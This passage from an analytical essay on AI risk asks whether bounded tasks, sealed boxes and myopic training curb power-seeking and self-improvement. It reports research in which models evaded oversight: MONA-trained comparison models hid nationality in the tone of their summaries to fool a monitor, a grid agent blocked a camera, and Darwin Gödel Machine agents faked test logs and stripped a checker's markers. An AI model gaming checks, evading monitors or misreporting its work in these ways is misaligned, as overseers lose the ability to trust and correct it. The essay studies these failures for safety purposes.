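Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to its professional forecasters and to AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

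| Season | Bots' score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The latest gap is so small that, if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) and now thinks they are close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his new view.

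The bots can read far more than any person and work much faster, and this has brought them roughly level with a small group of talented humans. That suggests judgement about world events will not stay a human speciality, but it is some way short of near-omniscience.

That could mean that the best people are already near the ceiling. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds a little support for this. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question, and by August 2026 it had tested 527 human and AI forecasters. After allowing for the number of tests, none had beaten the price. The bots may instead be passing through the human level on their way up, as chess programs did. Two seasons of near-ties aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The contests also test only prediction, while an AI that wanted a certain outcome could try to bring it about.

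### From limited foresight to limited power

Because of chaos, a superintelligence would not be omniscient and would sometimes fail to foresee the results of its own actions, however carefully it thought. This doesn't mean that people could stop it from taking control. A strong chess player doesn't know a beginner's next move but wins anyway, because she has a good reply to every likely one. To argue that limited foresight makes a superintelligence safe, someone would have to show that every route to control depends on long-range predictions that no system can make, or that people with their own AI tools could block the routes that don't. Opposition matters here because, by Bostrom's wise-singleton threshold, an unopposed power might need no more than human ability.

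Nobody has shown whether the ceiling on foresight is low. Barak and Edelman's thought experiment about two firms could be run in a simulated market with random shocks and many competitors. Their argument would gain support if replacing the human chief executive with stronger and stronger AIs made less and less difference as the time horizon grew. They have also called for research on how much larger models gain from their size in noisy environments. Forecasting contests will become more informative if they include questions about events several years away. If systems that far exceed people in mathematics and programming stayed level with superforecasters on such questions for years, the case for a low ceiling would be much stronger.

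Tests against an opponent would give the most direct evidence of how much power intelligence gives. In computer security, researchers could give attackers the strongest available model and defenders a slightly weaker one, then measure how often the defenders keep control of the network and how large the gap in ability must be before they lose it. For persuasion, they could compare AI with the best human persuaders over several weeks, on people who know that someone is trying to influence them and can talk to their friends about it. An AI that could persuade people only when they were alone and unprepared would be a much smaller threat than one that could persuade people who were expecting it.

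## Whether a task can be given a real end

An AI that finishes its task and stops has little use for power, however much its intelligence brings. Booking one seat to Oslo seems to be such a task, but Bostrom argues that an AI that always does whatever it expects to work best may never be quite finished.

### Counting paperclips for ever

Bostrom's most famous example is an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything within reach into paperclips. In *Superintelligence* he explains why asking for exactly one million may not prevent this. The AI makes a million paperclips and counts them, but it can't be completely certain of the result. It may have miscounted, its memories may be false, or it may have hallucinated the whole job. Another count, a better camera or a bigger computer would each make it slightly more certain, so it might always expect to do better by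 continuing than by stopping.

Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and anything else is worth 0. The first count has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and each recount finds and fixes nine out of ten remaining errors.

| Recounts | Chance that the number is wrong | Expected value | Gain from the latest recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
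| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 million | 0.9999999 | 0.0000009 |

The gain shrinks tenfold with each recount but never reaches zero. If recounting sacrifices nothing the AI values, it will recount and try to get more equipment to do so. Because its goal covers only paperclips, it ignores the electricity bill and the people who were using the land.

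Even a tiny penalty for each recount would make the AI stop. If the penalty were 0.000001, it would stop after three, because a fourth would gain slightly less than that. People don't check the front door all night, partly because they also want to sleep. Giving an AI several goals helps in the same way, because time spent checking one is lost to the others. But this protection is limited, because one action can serve several goals. An AI with the goals of owning a designer suit, a handbag and a watch could be unsure whether all three were genuine, and one huge computer for spotting fakes would help with all three.

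### Deadlines and angry neighbours

Gallow, the philosopher who doubts that a rational agent with random desires would seek resources, offers as a counterexample an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or upgrading its own mind would only delay the milk, so it would do neither.

He is right about the trip to the shop. But "as soon as possible" only makes the AI hurry, and it doesn't make further effort useless once the milk is in your fridge. There is still a small chance that the AI bought cream by accident or went to the house next door. If it did, it can fix the mistake, and sooner is better than later. So it has a reason to check, and checking no longer delays the errand.

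Adding "within the next ten minutes" to a request for milk gives the task a real end. By the eleventh minute the milk has either arrived or not, and discovering a mistake wouldn't help. Similarly, if the order is for exactly one million paperclips at midnight, every gain in the table falls to zero when midnight passes. The goal needs both limits, because the AI can go on checking if there is no deadline, and will make as many paperclips as it can until midnight if there is no set number.

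A deadline still leaves some doubt, because the AI has to read a clock. If it thinks there is one chance in a billion that its clock is fast and midnight hasn't come, a recount is worth a billionth of what it was worth before. That is still more than nothing, so the AI would carry on if checking had no downside at all. A deadline works best when checking also has some real downside. A deadline also doesn't restrain what the AI does beforehand. At Bostrom's estimate of a million times human speed, ten minutes would allow about 19 years of thought, and in that time the AI could start machinery that kept running after the deadline.

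The way other people might react can deter an AI from extreme measures, even if its goal includes no penalty for them. Suppose an AI has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year, and careful counting has cut the chance of a mistake in this year's batch to one in a billion. Seizing the world's computers to recount could gain it at most a billionth of a year's success. If there were even one chance in 1,000 that people would respond by shutting it down before the next batch, it would expect to lose a thousandth of next year's success, which is a million times as much, so it would leave the computers alone. The same reasoning applies to a single order if angry people might melt some of the paperclips down.

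This is a good argument against endless recounting as long as the AI believes people could win, so it is weakest for the most powerful systems. A yearly order, unlike a single order with a deadline, also gives the AI a lasting reason to resist closure, as Omohundro's chess robot has. Even a 1% yearly risk of closure would be ten million times the risk of a miscount.

### A bounded goal inside an unbounded machine

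In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick floods the workshop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the broomstick a much more careful order. It has until 1 p.m. to fill one cauldron, and it scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 if it isn't.

The workshop still floods, because the goal is limited in space, time and amount but the broomstick's way of choosing actions is not. The broomstick picks whatever action gives the highest expected score, and a careful reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to something that could conceivably be false. Its camera might be faulty, for example, so one more bucket makes success a little more likely, and it keeps pouring until 1 p.m.

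Arbital therefore changes the rule for choosing a plan. The broomstick should accept any plan that it expects to have at least a 95% chance of success, carry it out and do no more. Under that rule, the paperclip AI would have stopped before its first recount. The rule seems to make filling a cauldron a real task, because ever more strenuous plans no longer rank higher and higher.

However, the rule sets a minimum for success without limiting effort or damage. It permits flooding the workshop, since that also fills the cauldron with a probability above 95%. It also lets the broomstick make a second broomstick that follows the old rule, like the lazy AI that builds a hard-working one. Researchers call the missing property "mild optimisation", meaning that an AI does a job reasonably well, stops, and doesn't create something that tries harder. Arbital lists it as an open problem.

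The same requirement applies to every process inside the AI, not only to its main goal. Suppose the paperclip AI counts its paperclips only once, but one of its parts has the job of making its memory as efficient as possible. That job has no end, because there may always be another byte to save. An ordinary memory manager would save a few per cent and then find no more improvements. A brilliant one might rent computers to search for better ways of compressing data, even after the paperclips were finished. The makers would have to check every part of the AI for goals with no end, including the parts they think of as housekeeping.

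Designers could give a task a real end fairly well in ordinary software. Programmers routinely set time and memory limits on a process, and the operating system ends the process when it exceeds them. This is much harder inside a neural network, where nobody wrote the parts or has a complete list of them. An external limit on the whole system would still apply, but safety would then depend on the limit holding rather than on the AI having nothing more to gain.

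### An agent that lives in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) tried to design a generally intelligent agent that has nothing to gain from the outside world. They call it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, where "myopic" means short-sighted.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a set number of these steps. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step.

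Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to build something that would take over the world. The operator would have to leave the room first, and by then BoMAI's rewards for that episode would be final. BoMAI could then act outside the room through the operator, as Yudkowsky and Soares's boxed AI did through Alice, but doing so could no longer increase those rewards.

BoMAI also needs to become intelligent. It starts with a huge collection of world-models, hypotheses about how its actions lead to replies and rewards, and shifts its confidence between them as evidence comes in. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn from the results. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely such an episode becomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's episodes become rare and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the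 mentor would. They suspect it would do far better than any human, because people learn only a fraction of what they could from their observations.

#### The reward in the memory chip

The sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI's world model also has to reflect this. The operator's reward is stored in a memory cell, so BoMAI could model its reward either as the number the operator typed or as the number the cell finally contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, the two hypotheses fit all its experience equally well. Under the second, BoMAI could expect more reward from tricking the operator into leaving and starting some process that later changes the cell.

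Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory than a model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode and tracks only the room. They multiply a model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each memory cell that the model may use during an episode. Ten extra cells cut the weight to about a thousandth if β is 0.5, and to a ten-billionth if β is 0.1.

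They call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their safety theorem is about the model that BoMAI considers most probable and uses for planning:

As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, after some episode, BoMAI's chosen model is benign in every later episode.

The theorem relies on two main assumptions:

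- The truth is among BoMAI's hypotheses, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world does.

The second assumption is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect support from a public leaderboard of game-playing agents, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room has to block every route by which information could escape.

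The first assumption is why nobody can run BoMAI. Its hypotheses might have to include every computable function to be sure of including the truth. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside a great many alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". They compare it to minimax, an exhaustive method for playing games, which nobody can apply in full to chess but which preceded practical chess programs.

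As the word "asymptotically" in the paper's title indicates, the theorem covers BoMAI's eventual behavior and doesn't establish when that behavior begins. For the early period there is only an informal argument that BoMAI should quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there.

BoMAI would also seek high reward rather than the truth. If the operator asked for a cancer treatment, it would have an incentive to propose a convincing one. Cohen and colleagues think operators could correct this by trial and error, for instance by asking in a later episode for the best argument against the last proposal. This seems reasonable if a mistake means a failed drug trial, but much less so if the convincing plan has irreversible effects on the outside world. BoMAI would have no motive either to cause or to avoid such effects.

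### Training a model to look one step ahead

The idea behind the sealed room can be used without the impossible computer. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to training language models.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Ordinarily, it credits an action with both its immediate reward and the rewards that follow later. This teaches a model to plan, but it can also teach it to set up a cheat now that earns a reward later. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a form of reinforcement learning that credits each action only with its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the job. The foresight comes from the overseer, who must not look at how things actually turned out.

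In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, and an automatic judge scored them for validity and correctness. It then wrote the program, which was scored mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9 at the first step, but a program can score 1.0 on the easy ones and only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests by the total from both steps, which is 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA rewards that choice by the first score alone, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

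Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, varying the random choices. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured scores were high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it hadn't seen. The models trained with MONA had lower measured scores but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Across five training runs with each method, the penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so all the models appeared to obey the rule.

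The ordinarily trained models cheated by encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of their summaries. One model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances less favourably. These models scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, and their scores collapsed when the researchers changed only the nationality in the application. The models trained with MONA scored about as well as an honest decision-maker could, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

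The model did invent a hidden code, but probably not because of the monitor. In one run the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training began.

A third experiment used a much simpler program in a grid world, where longer plans were possible. The program earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected the first box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With a horizon of one step and good guidance from the overseer, it pushed one box in and the game ended.

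The method fails if information about results leaks into the overseer's judgement. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and seeing how well that copy's decision turned out, and the cheating came back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that fits into one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. Developers have to choose steps small enough to judge accurately. A model could also still pursue long plans it learned in another part of its training.

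MONA has a drawback too, since it can rule out good strategies that overseers don't understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and present it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. That is sensible, but it means developers would have to give up performance when it was most impressive.

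### The Riemann hypothesis

In another example from Bostrom's book, besides the paperclip one, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. This task seems to have a perfectly clear end. But as Williams (2026) retells the story in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged for computing, to get as much computing power as possible for the problem. Davis had such stories in mind when he warned against giving a program a blank cheque.

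On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Finding it caused no catastrophe, but how reassuring that is depends on how the work went.

#### How the work stopped

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within about a day that the formal statement was the right one, the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and the proof was valid. They used several independent checking programs, two of which come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

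Some doubt always remains, as it did with the paperclips. Williams points out that the proof could still be wrong if every one of those programs had an unnoticed bug. The mathematicians decided this was unlikely enough, declared full confidence and congratulated Alpöge. In Arbital's terms, they stopped when they reached a threshold.

People also divided up the work that led to the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises *Quanta Magazine*'s account of months of repeated work in which an expert guided Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and led Claude to the right version of the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. This looks more like a long series of commands to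 a genie than a single order to prove the theorem at any cost.

It is harder to say how tight the limits were. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Without that figure, or an account of what Claude had permission to do, outsiders can't tell whether Claude came close to a limit.

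#### An AI that needed encouragement

More is public about an earlier attempt that failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of small programs. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens (short pieces of text).

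Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis but didn't prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of Riemann's function lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. It then had copies of itself review the argument, look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and prove it again from scratch. Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

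This is almost the reverse of Bostrom's story. An AI with a famously difficult goal did a finite amount of checking and referred its remaining doubts to a person. Its main fault was giving up too early, and most of Sumner's messages told it to keep going. A longer run on another theorem also ended uneventfully. Anthropic reports that Claude worked for eleven days, largely on its own, on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People supplied a one-line statement of the goal and occasional encouragement or advice on priorities, and Claude wrote the rest.

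These cases refute the idea that any AI capable of proving such theorems must try to seize every resource it can for the task. They are much weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which concerns an AI that maximises expected value, cares about nothing except its goal and is able to seize resources. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude chooses its actions that way, and nobody tested what it would have done if it had been able to take over a data centre. Other models have gone beyond their assigned tasks in ordinary use.

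Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a checker can confirm when the job is done, whereas most of the work in a hospital or a government department has no such checker. Even in mathematics, proving the theorem and getting the checker to accept something are different goals. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that when AI models became good at finding bugs, some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. But the worry helped to persuade Lean's developers that they needed checkers that had themselves been proved correct.

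#### Reassurance or warning?

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes the proof as a hopeful sign. Claude did superhuman research without showing any broad ambitions in the world, and people could leave it working for weeks. Snider thinks such a system might be able to do AI safety research in the same way. Part of his evidence is that there was no news of Claude breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. This is weak evidence, since a company might not notice or announce a minor trespass. A commenter on the post expects such good behaviour to fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong reason to abandon it.

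The mathematician Olle Häggström draws the opposite conclusion in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). He argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, so he takes the proof as a sign that AI may be able to start improving itself within months. Some people said that the hypothesis must have been easier to prove than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Soares's reply that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might be easier than everyone thought too.

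Snider and Häggström can both be right, because the two tasks differ in whether success is likely to lead to more work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is finished when the checker accepts it. An algorithm that cuts the cost of training models by 10% is just as easy to test, but a further 10% cut may be possible, and the developer who asked for the first will probably ask for the next.

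## Whether withholding code prevents self-improvement

An AI without access to its own code can still help build its successor. The protection gained by withholding the code therefore depends partly on whether an AI that rewrites itself is more dangerous than one that helps write its successor. Yudkowsky argued about this question on Arbital with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback.

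### An AI made of known algorithms

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not modify itself much. Its advantage over other systems would have to come from something else, such as a huge number of computers. Yudkowsky imagines running algorithms like those of deep learning on Google's or Amazon's machines and getting an AI that could work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology. People would continuously monitor its processes and every problem it worked on. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since done much of the protein work with a human-made design.

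Several problems would be much simpler if the AI didn't change its own code. One is reflective stability, which is whether an AI that rewrites itself keeps the goals its makers gave it. Another is finding which parts of the AI's model of the world represent the things its makers care about. If the makers of a hospital system locate its concept of a patient, they can rely on it for as long as the system thinks in the same way, but a rewrite could replace it with something they wouldn't recognise. Limits on dangerous abilities would also last longer, since the AI couldn't write itself a better way of hacking after it had been tested.

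The builders would give up whatever the AI could have gained by improving itself, and nobody knows how much that is. Suppose a careful company has ten times as many computers as a reckless rival. If the rival's AI rewrites itself to use its computers three times as efficiently, the careful company stays well ahead. If the gain is thirtyfold, the rival has in effect three times as much computing power as the careful company. Yudkowsky gives this uncertainty as one reason MIRI doesn't study only such designs.

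Yudkowsky also warns that an AI may improve itself even if its builders intend it not to. People can't rewire their brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from how their brains do it, so they built calculators from what they found around them. An AI without access to its code might do something similar if it preferred to think differently from how it does. For example, a logistics system that loses track of long plans might start keeping notes in a shared spreadsheet, write small programs to sort them, and eventually leave most of its planning to those programs. Its weights would be unchanged, but much of its thinking would now happen in software that nobody had tested. People could watch constantly for this, but Yudkowsky expects that they would miss some cases. He therefore thinks that even the builders of an AI meant not to improve itself need to study self-modification,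 so that they can make one that has little wish to think differently.

### Is a successor any different?

Christiano replied that he saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems designing and writing other AI systems. People already use powerful software to build AI, and he expected that software to improve, probably smoothly, until human help no longer made any difference. He argued that if people can control one year's AI systems, using those systems to help design the next year's doesn't make the new ones much harder to control. And if an AI builds a successor against its makers' wishes, they had already lost control of that AI.

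Christiano did see one case where the distinction would matter. Suppose a cautious project has persuaded every rival to stop, and then its own AI secretly makes another AI that becomes more powerful than the project within days. A small failure inside the project would have turned into a catastrophe. He thought this scenario required an extreme view of how fast AI can improve.

Yudkowsky answered that scenarios like this were the ones that worried him. He thought it was harder to make an AI safe than to make it capable, and that an AI that was good at writing AI algorithms would help "not at all" with safety. One of his examples was Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could improve some of its own rules, though its author, Douglas Lenat, still had to handle every problem of control. He accepted that people can describe an ordinary neural network in training as "improving itself", but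 he was concerned about changes so deep that the existing methods of understanding and controlling the system stop working.

Christiano wasn't convinced. He suggested a milder reason for concern: a computer can check whether a new algorithm learns faster, while checking whether an AI is safe may require asking a person. That could leave people with an advantage in safety work for longer than in other research, but it doesn't imply that AI would be useless at it. He also granted that keeping the same design for longer makes control easier in some respects.

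Christiano has the better argument about the definition, because a company that replaces its model with one the model designed ends up in much the same position as a company whose model rewrote itself. But Yudkowsky's worry still applies, because people can lose their understanding of a successor just as easily. His proposal also looks weaker now than when he made it. It relied on known algorithms to keep the AI's thinking reasonably transparent, but with today's neural networks, people know the training algorithm and understand little of what it produces, even if the weights stay the same for years.

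### Improvement that comes from research

Drexler reaches a view close to Christiano's by looking at how people develop AI. Research consists of many tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can also take over these, which would speed up AI development. Drexler points out that "stable systems build stable systems", and that nothing in this argument requires a system that alters itself.

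He also thinks a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than a loosely connected set of tools that improve AI technology. Combining the tools into one system doesn't make them any simpler. By the time anyone could build such an agent, AI services could already do what people would want it for. He therefore expects self-modifying agents to become less worth building even as they become easier to build.

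If Drexler is right, a developer loses little by withholding code access but also gains much less protection from it. Suppose a laboratory has a set of AI research services, none of which can write to its own files. Every three months they produce a new set that is 1.5 times as good at research. After two years, the newest services are about 26 times as good as the first (1.5^8 ≈ 25.6). The laboratory has achieved recursive self-improvement even though no system has changed itself.

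Restricting a model's access to its own code would still be worthwhile, because people would be using a version that somebody had tested, and every improvement would have to go through a release, which people can refuse. A model that rewrote itself would skip that step. How much the step helps depends on how good the tests are and whether the testers have time to run them.

Drexler thinks improvement of the basic technology could be "open-ended, recursive, and fast, yet non-problematic", with people guiding and monitoring it from outside the loop and taking most care over the applications. Whether it is non-problematic depends heavily on testers still being able to find faults. A fault in a training method could affect every model the method produces, including models that help design the next method. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic has a similar concern. In the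 company's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, occasional faults in the models' aims could build on one another, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control.

### How much an AI could gain by rewriting itself

Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, doubted that an AI could get very far on its own. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's equation, which divides effort by difficulty and gives exponential growth if only the effort rises with intelligence. Benthall asks what happens if difficulty grows too. Writing *I* for intelligence, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for positive constants, he gets

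rate of improvement = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*).

As *I* grows, *b* and *d* matter less, and the rate approaches the constant *a*/*c*. Suppose an AI's effort is ten times its intelligence. In one case the difficulty is always 10, and in the other it starts at 10 and rises by 1 for each unit of intelligence the AI gains.

| Intelligence | Monthly gain if difficulty is constant | Monthly gain if difficulty rises |
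|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

Difficulty might well rise in this way, since researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. But an AI that gained nearly ten times its original intelligence every month would still surpass people quite soon. Whether steady growth is slow enough to be safe depends on *a*/*c*, which nobody has measured. Benthall himself says this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

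His other argument concerns prediction, which he takes to be part of any improvement in intelligence. He models the AI as an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Suppose that 10% of drugs of a certain type work. A trial gives a good result 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After one good result, the chance that the drug works is

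(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

An AI that did this calculation badly could rewrite itself to get the exact answer, and to get it sooner, up to the maximum speed of its hardware, but it couldn't improve on the exact answer. It could change its starting belief of 10%, but without new evidence it would have no good reason to think the new number was better. A second good result would raise the chance to 64%, but somebody would have to run another trial to get one.

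Benthall concludes that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data to improve its predictions, and that both depend on the world around it. He would like people to worry less about self-modification and more about policy on who can collect and store data. His argument suggests that controlling an AI's computers and data is likely to limit it more effectively than hiding its code.

The limit Benthall describes is real, but it applies to a perfect reasoner, and present systems may be far below it. An AI that has read a thousand papers and missed a connection between two of them could improve a lot without reading another. Mathematics requires no new observations of the world. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so a system with access to a data centre could gather much of the data it needed to improve AI without affecting anything outside. Benthall's argument is strongest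 for medicine, politics and other subjects in which evidence arrives slowly.

### An AI that distrusts its offspring

Even an AI that could build a more powerful one might choose not to. The economist Joshua Gans argues this in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), using a model of a "jungle" economy, in which everyone has a certain amount of power and can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. A new AI whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no power, so it can get metal only by trading for it.

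Gans assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only from an AI that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would have a different goal from the paperclip AI, want as many resources as possible and be stronger, which are the same conditions that make a paperclip AI dangerous to people. It would take the paperclip AI's metal to gain still more power, and there would be no more paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresees this leaves the specialist switched off and carries on trading, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

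Even if the paperclip AI gave its offspring the goal of collecting metal and handing it over, Gans argues, the offspring could never be sure that its job was finished. It would see some chance that its parent needed more power, or needed the offspring to stay switched on, and would keep using metal for those purposes. This is the familiar problem of the AI that keeps counting its paperclips, except that here the paperclip AI is the one harmed.

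The model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumption that loss of control is certain. Suppose the paperclip AI can make a million paperclips by trading, or a billion if its offspring seizes the world's metal and hands it over. If there is a 1% chance that the offspring will be loyal, the AI can expect ten million paperclips from switching it on, ten times what it gets by trading. An AI that maximised the expected number of paperclips would take the gamble. Its chances would be better still if it were good at making other AIs obey, as a superintelligence might be.

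Gans acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could change itself and bind its later self to its original goals, because it wouldn't need offspring. This is a reason to withhold code. An AI that can't modify itself has to rely on a separate AI that it may not trust, so the restriction helps make Gans's first assumption true.

His argument gives little reason, however, to think that AI won't improve through research. In the model, the paperclip AI switches on AIs that do research because they have no power and it can cut off their resources. In practice, a research AI that found a better training algorithm might make every model better at hacking and persuasion, so research is hard to separate from power. The paperclip AI's caution also matters only when it makes the decision, and a company that wants a successor will usually ask its present model to help.

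### An agent that rewrote its scaffold

Researchers have tested what happens when people do grant a model access to its own weights or scaffold. In the studies by Zweiger's and Fan's groups, models changed their own weights with some success, using means that the researchers supplied. The best-known experiment on scaffolds is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's much older Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with a test.

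They started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Their program then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of all the agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have it read the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming problems and propose a new feature for itself.
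3. Have it write that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent. If it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the weaker agents, because a change that looks useless at first can make a later one possible. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a procedure for reviewing their own work. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The researchers also ran one version in which the agent doing the modifying never improved and another that kept no archive, and both did worse.

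The agents couldn't change the weights of their language models or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues note that agents of this kind could in principle rewrite the programs that train their models, but they left that for later because training is so expensive. The system still more than doubled its scores by editing ordinary software. A developer who restricts access only to the weights therefore can't assume that the system's abilities will stay at the level measured in testing. Improvements to the scaffold can probably raise scores only so far, though, since newer models have passed 50% on SWE-bench with scaffolds that people wrote.

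Some of the apparent improvement was false. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the research, described agents that claimed to have tested their code and wrote logs of tests that had never run. The researchers then asked the system to reduce these fabrications, and scored it with a checker that searched the agent's output for certain markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every change.

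That agent could get around the checker by editing the code that produced the checker's evidence. The same thing could happen to a company that lets a system improve its scaffold but keeps the safety monitor in a separate, locked program. If the monitor reads logs that the scaffold writes, the company has to lock the logging code as well.

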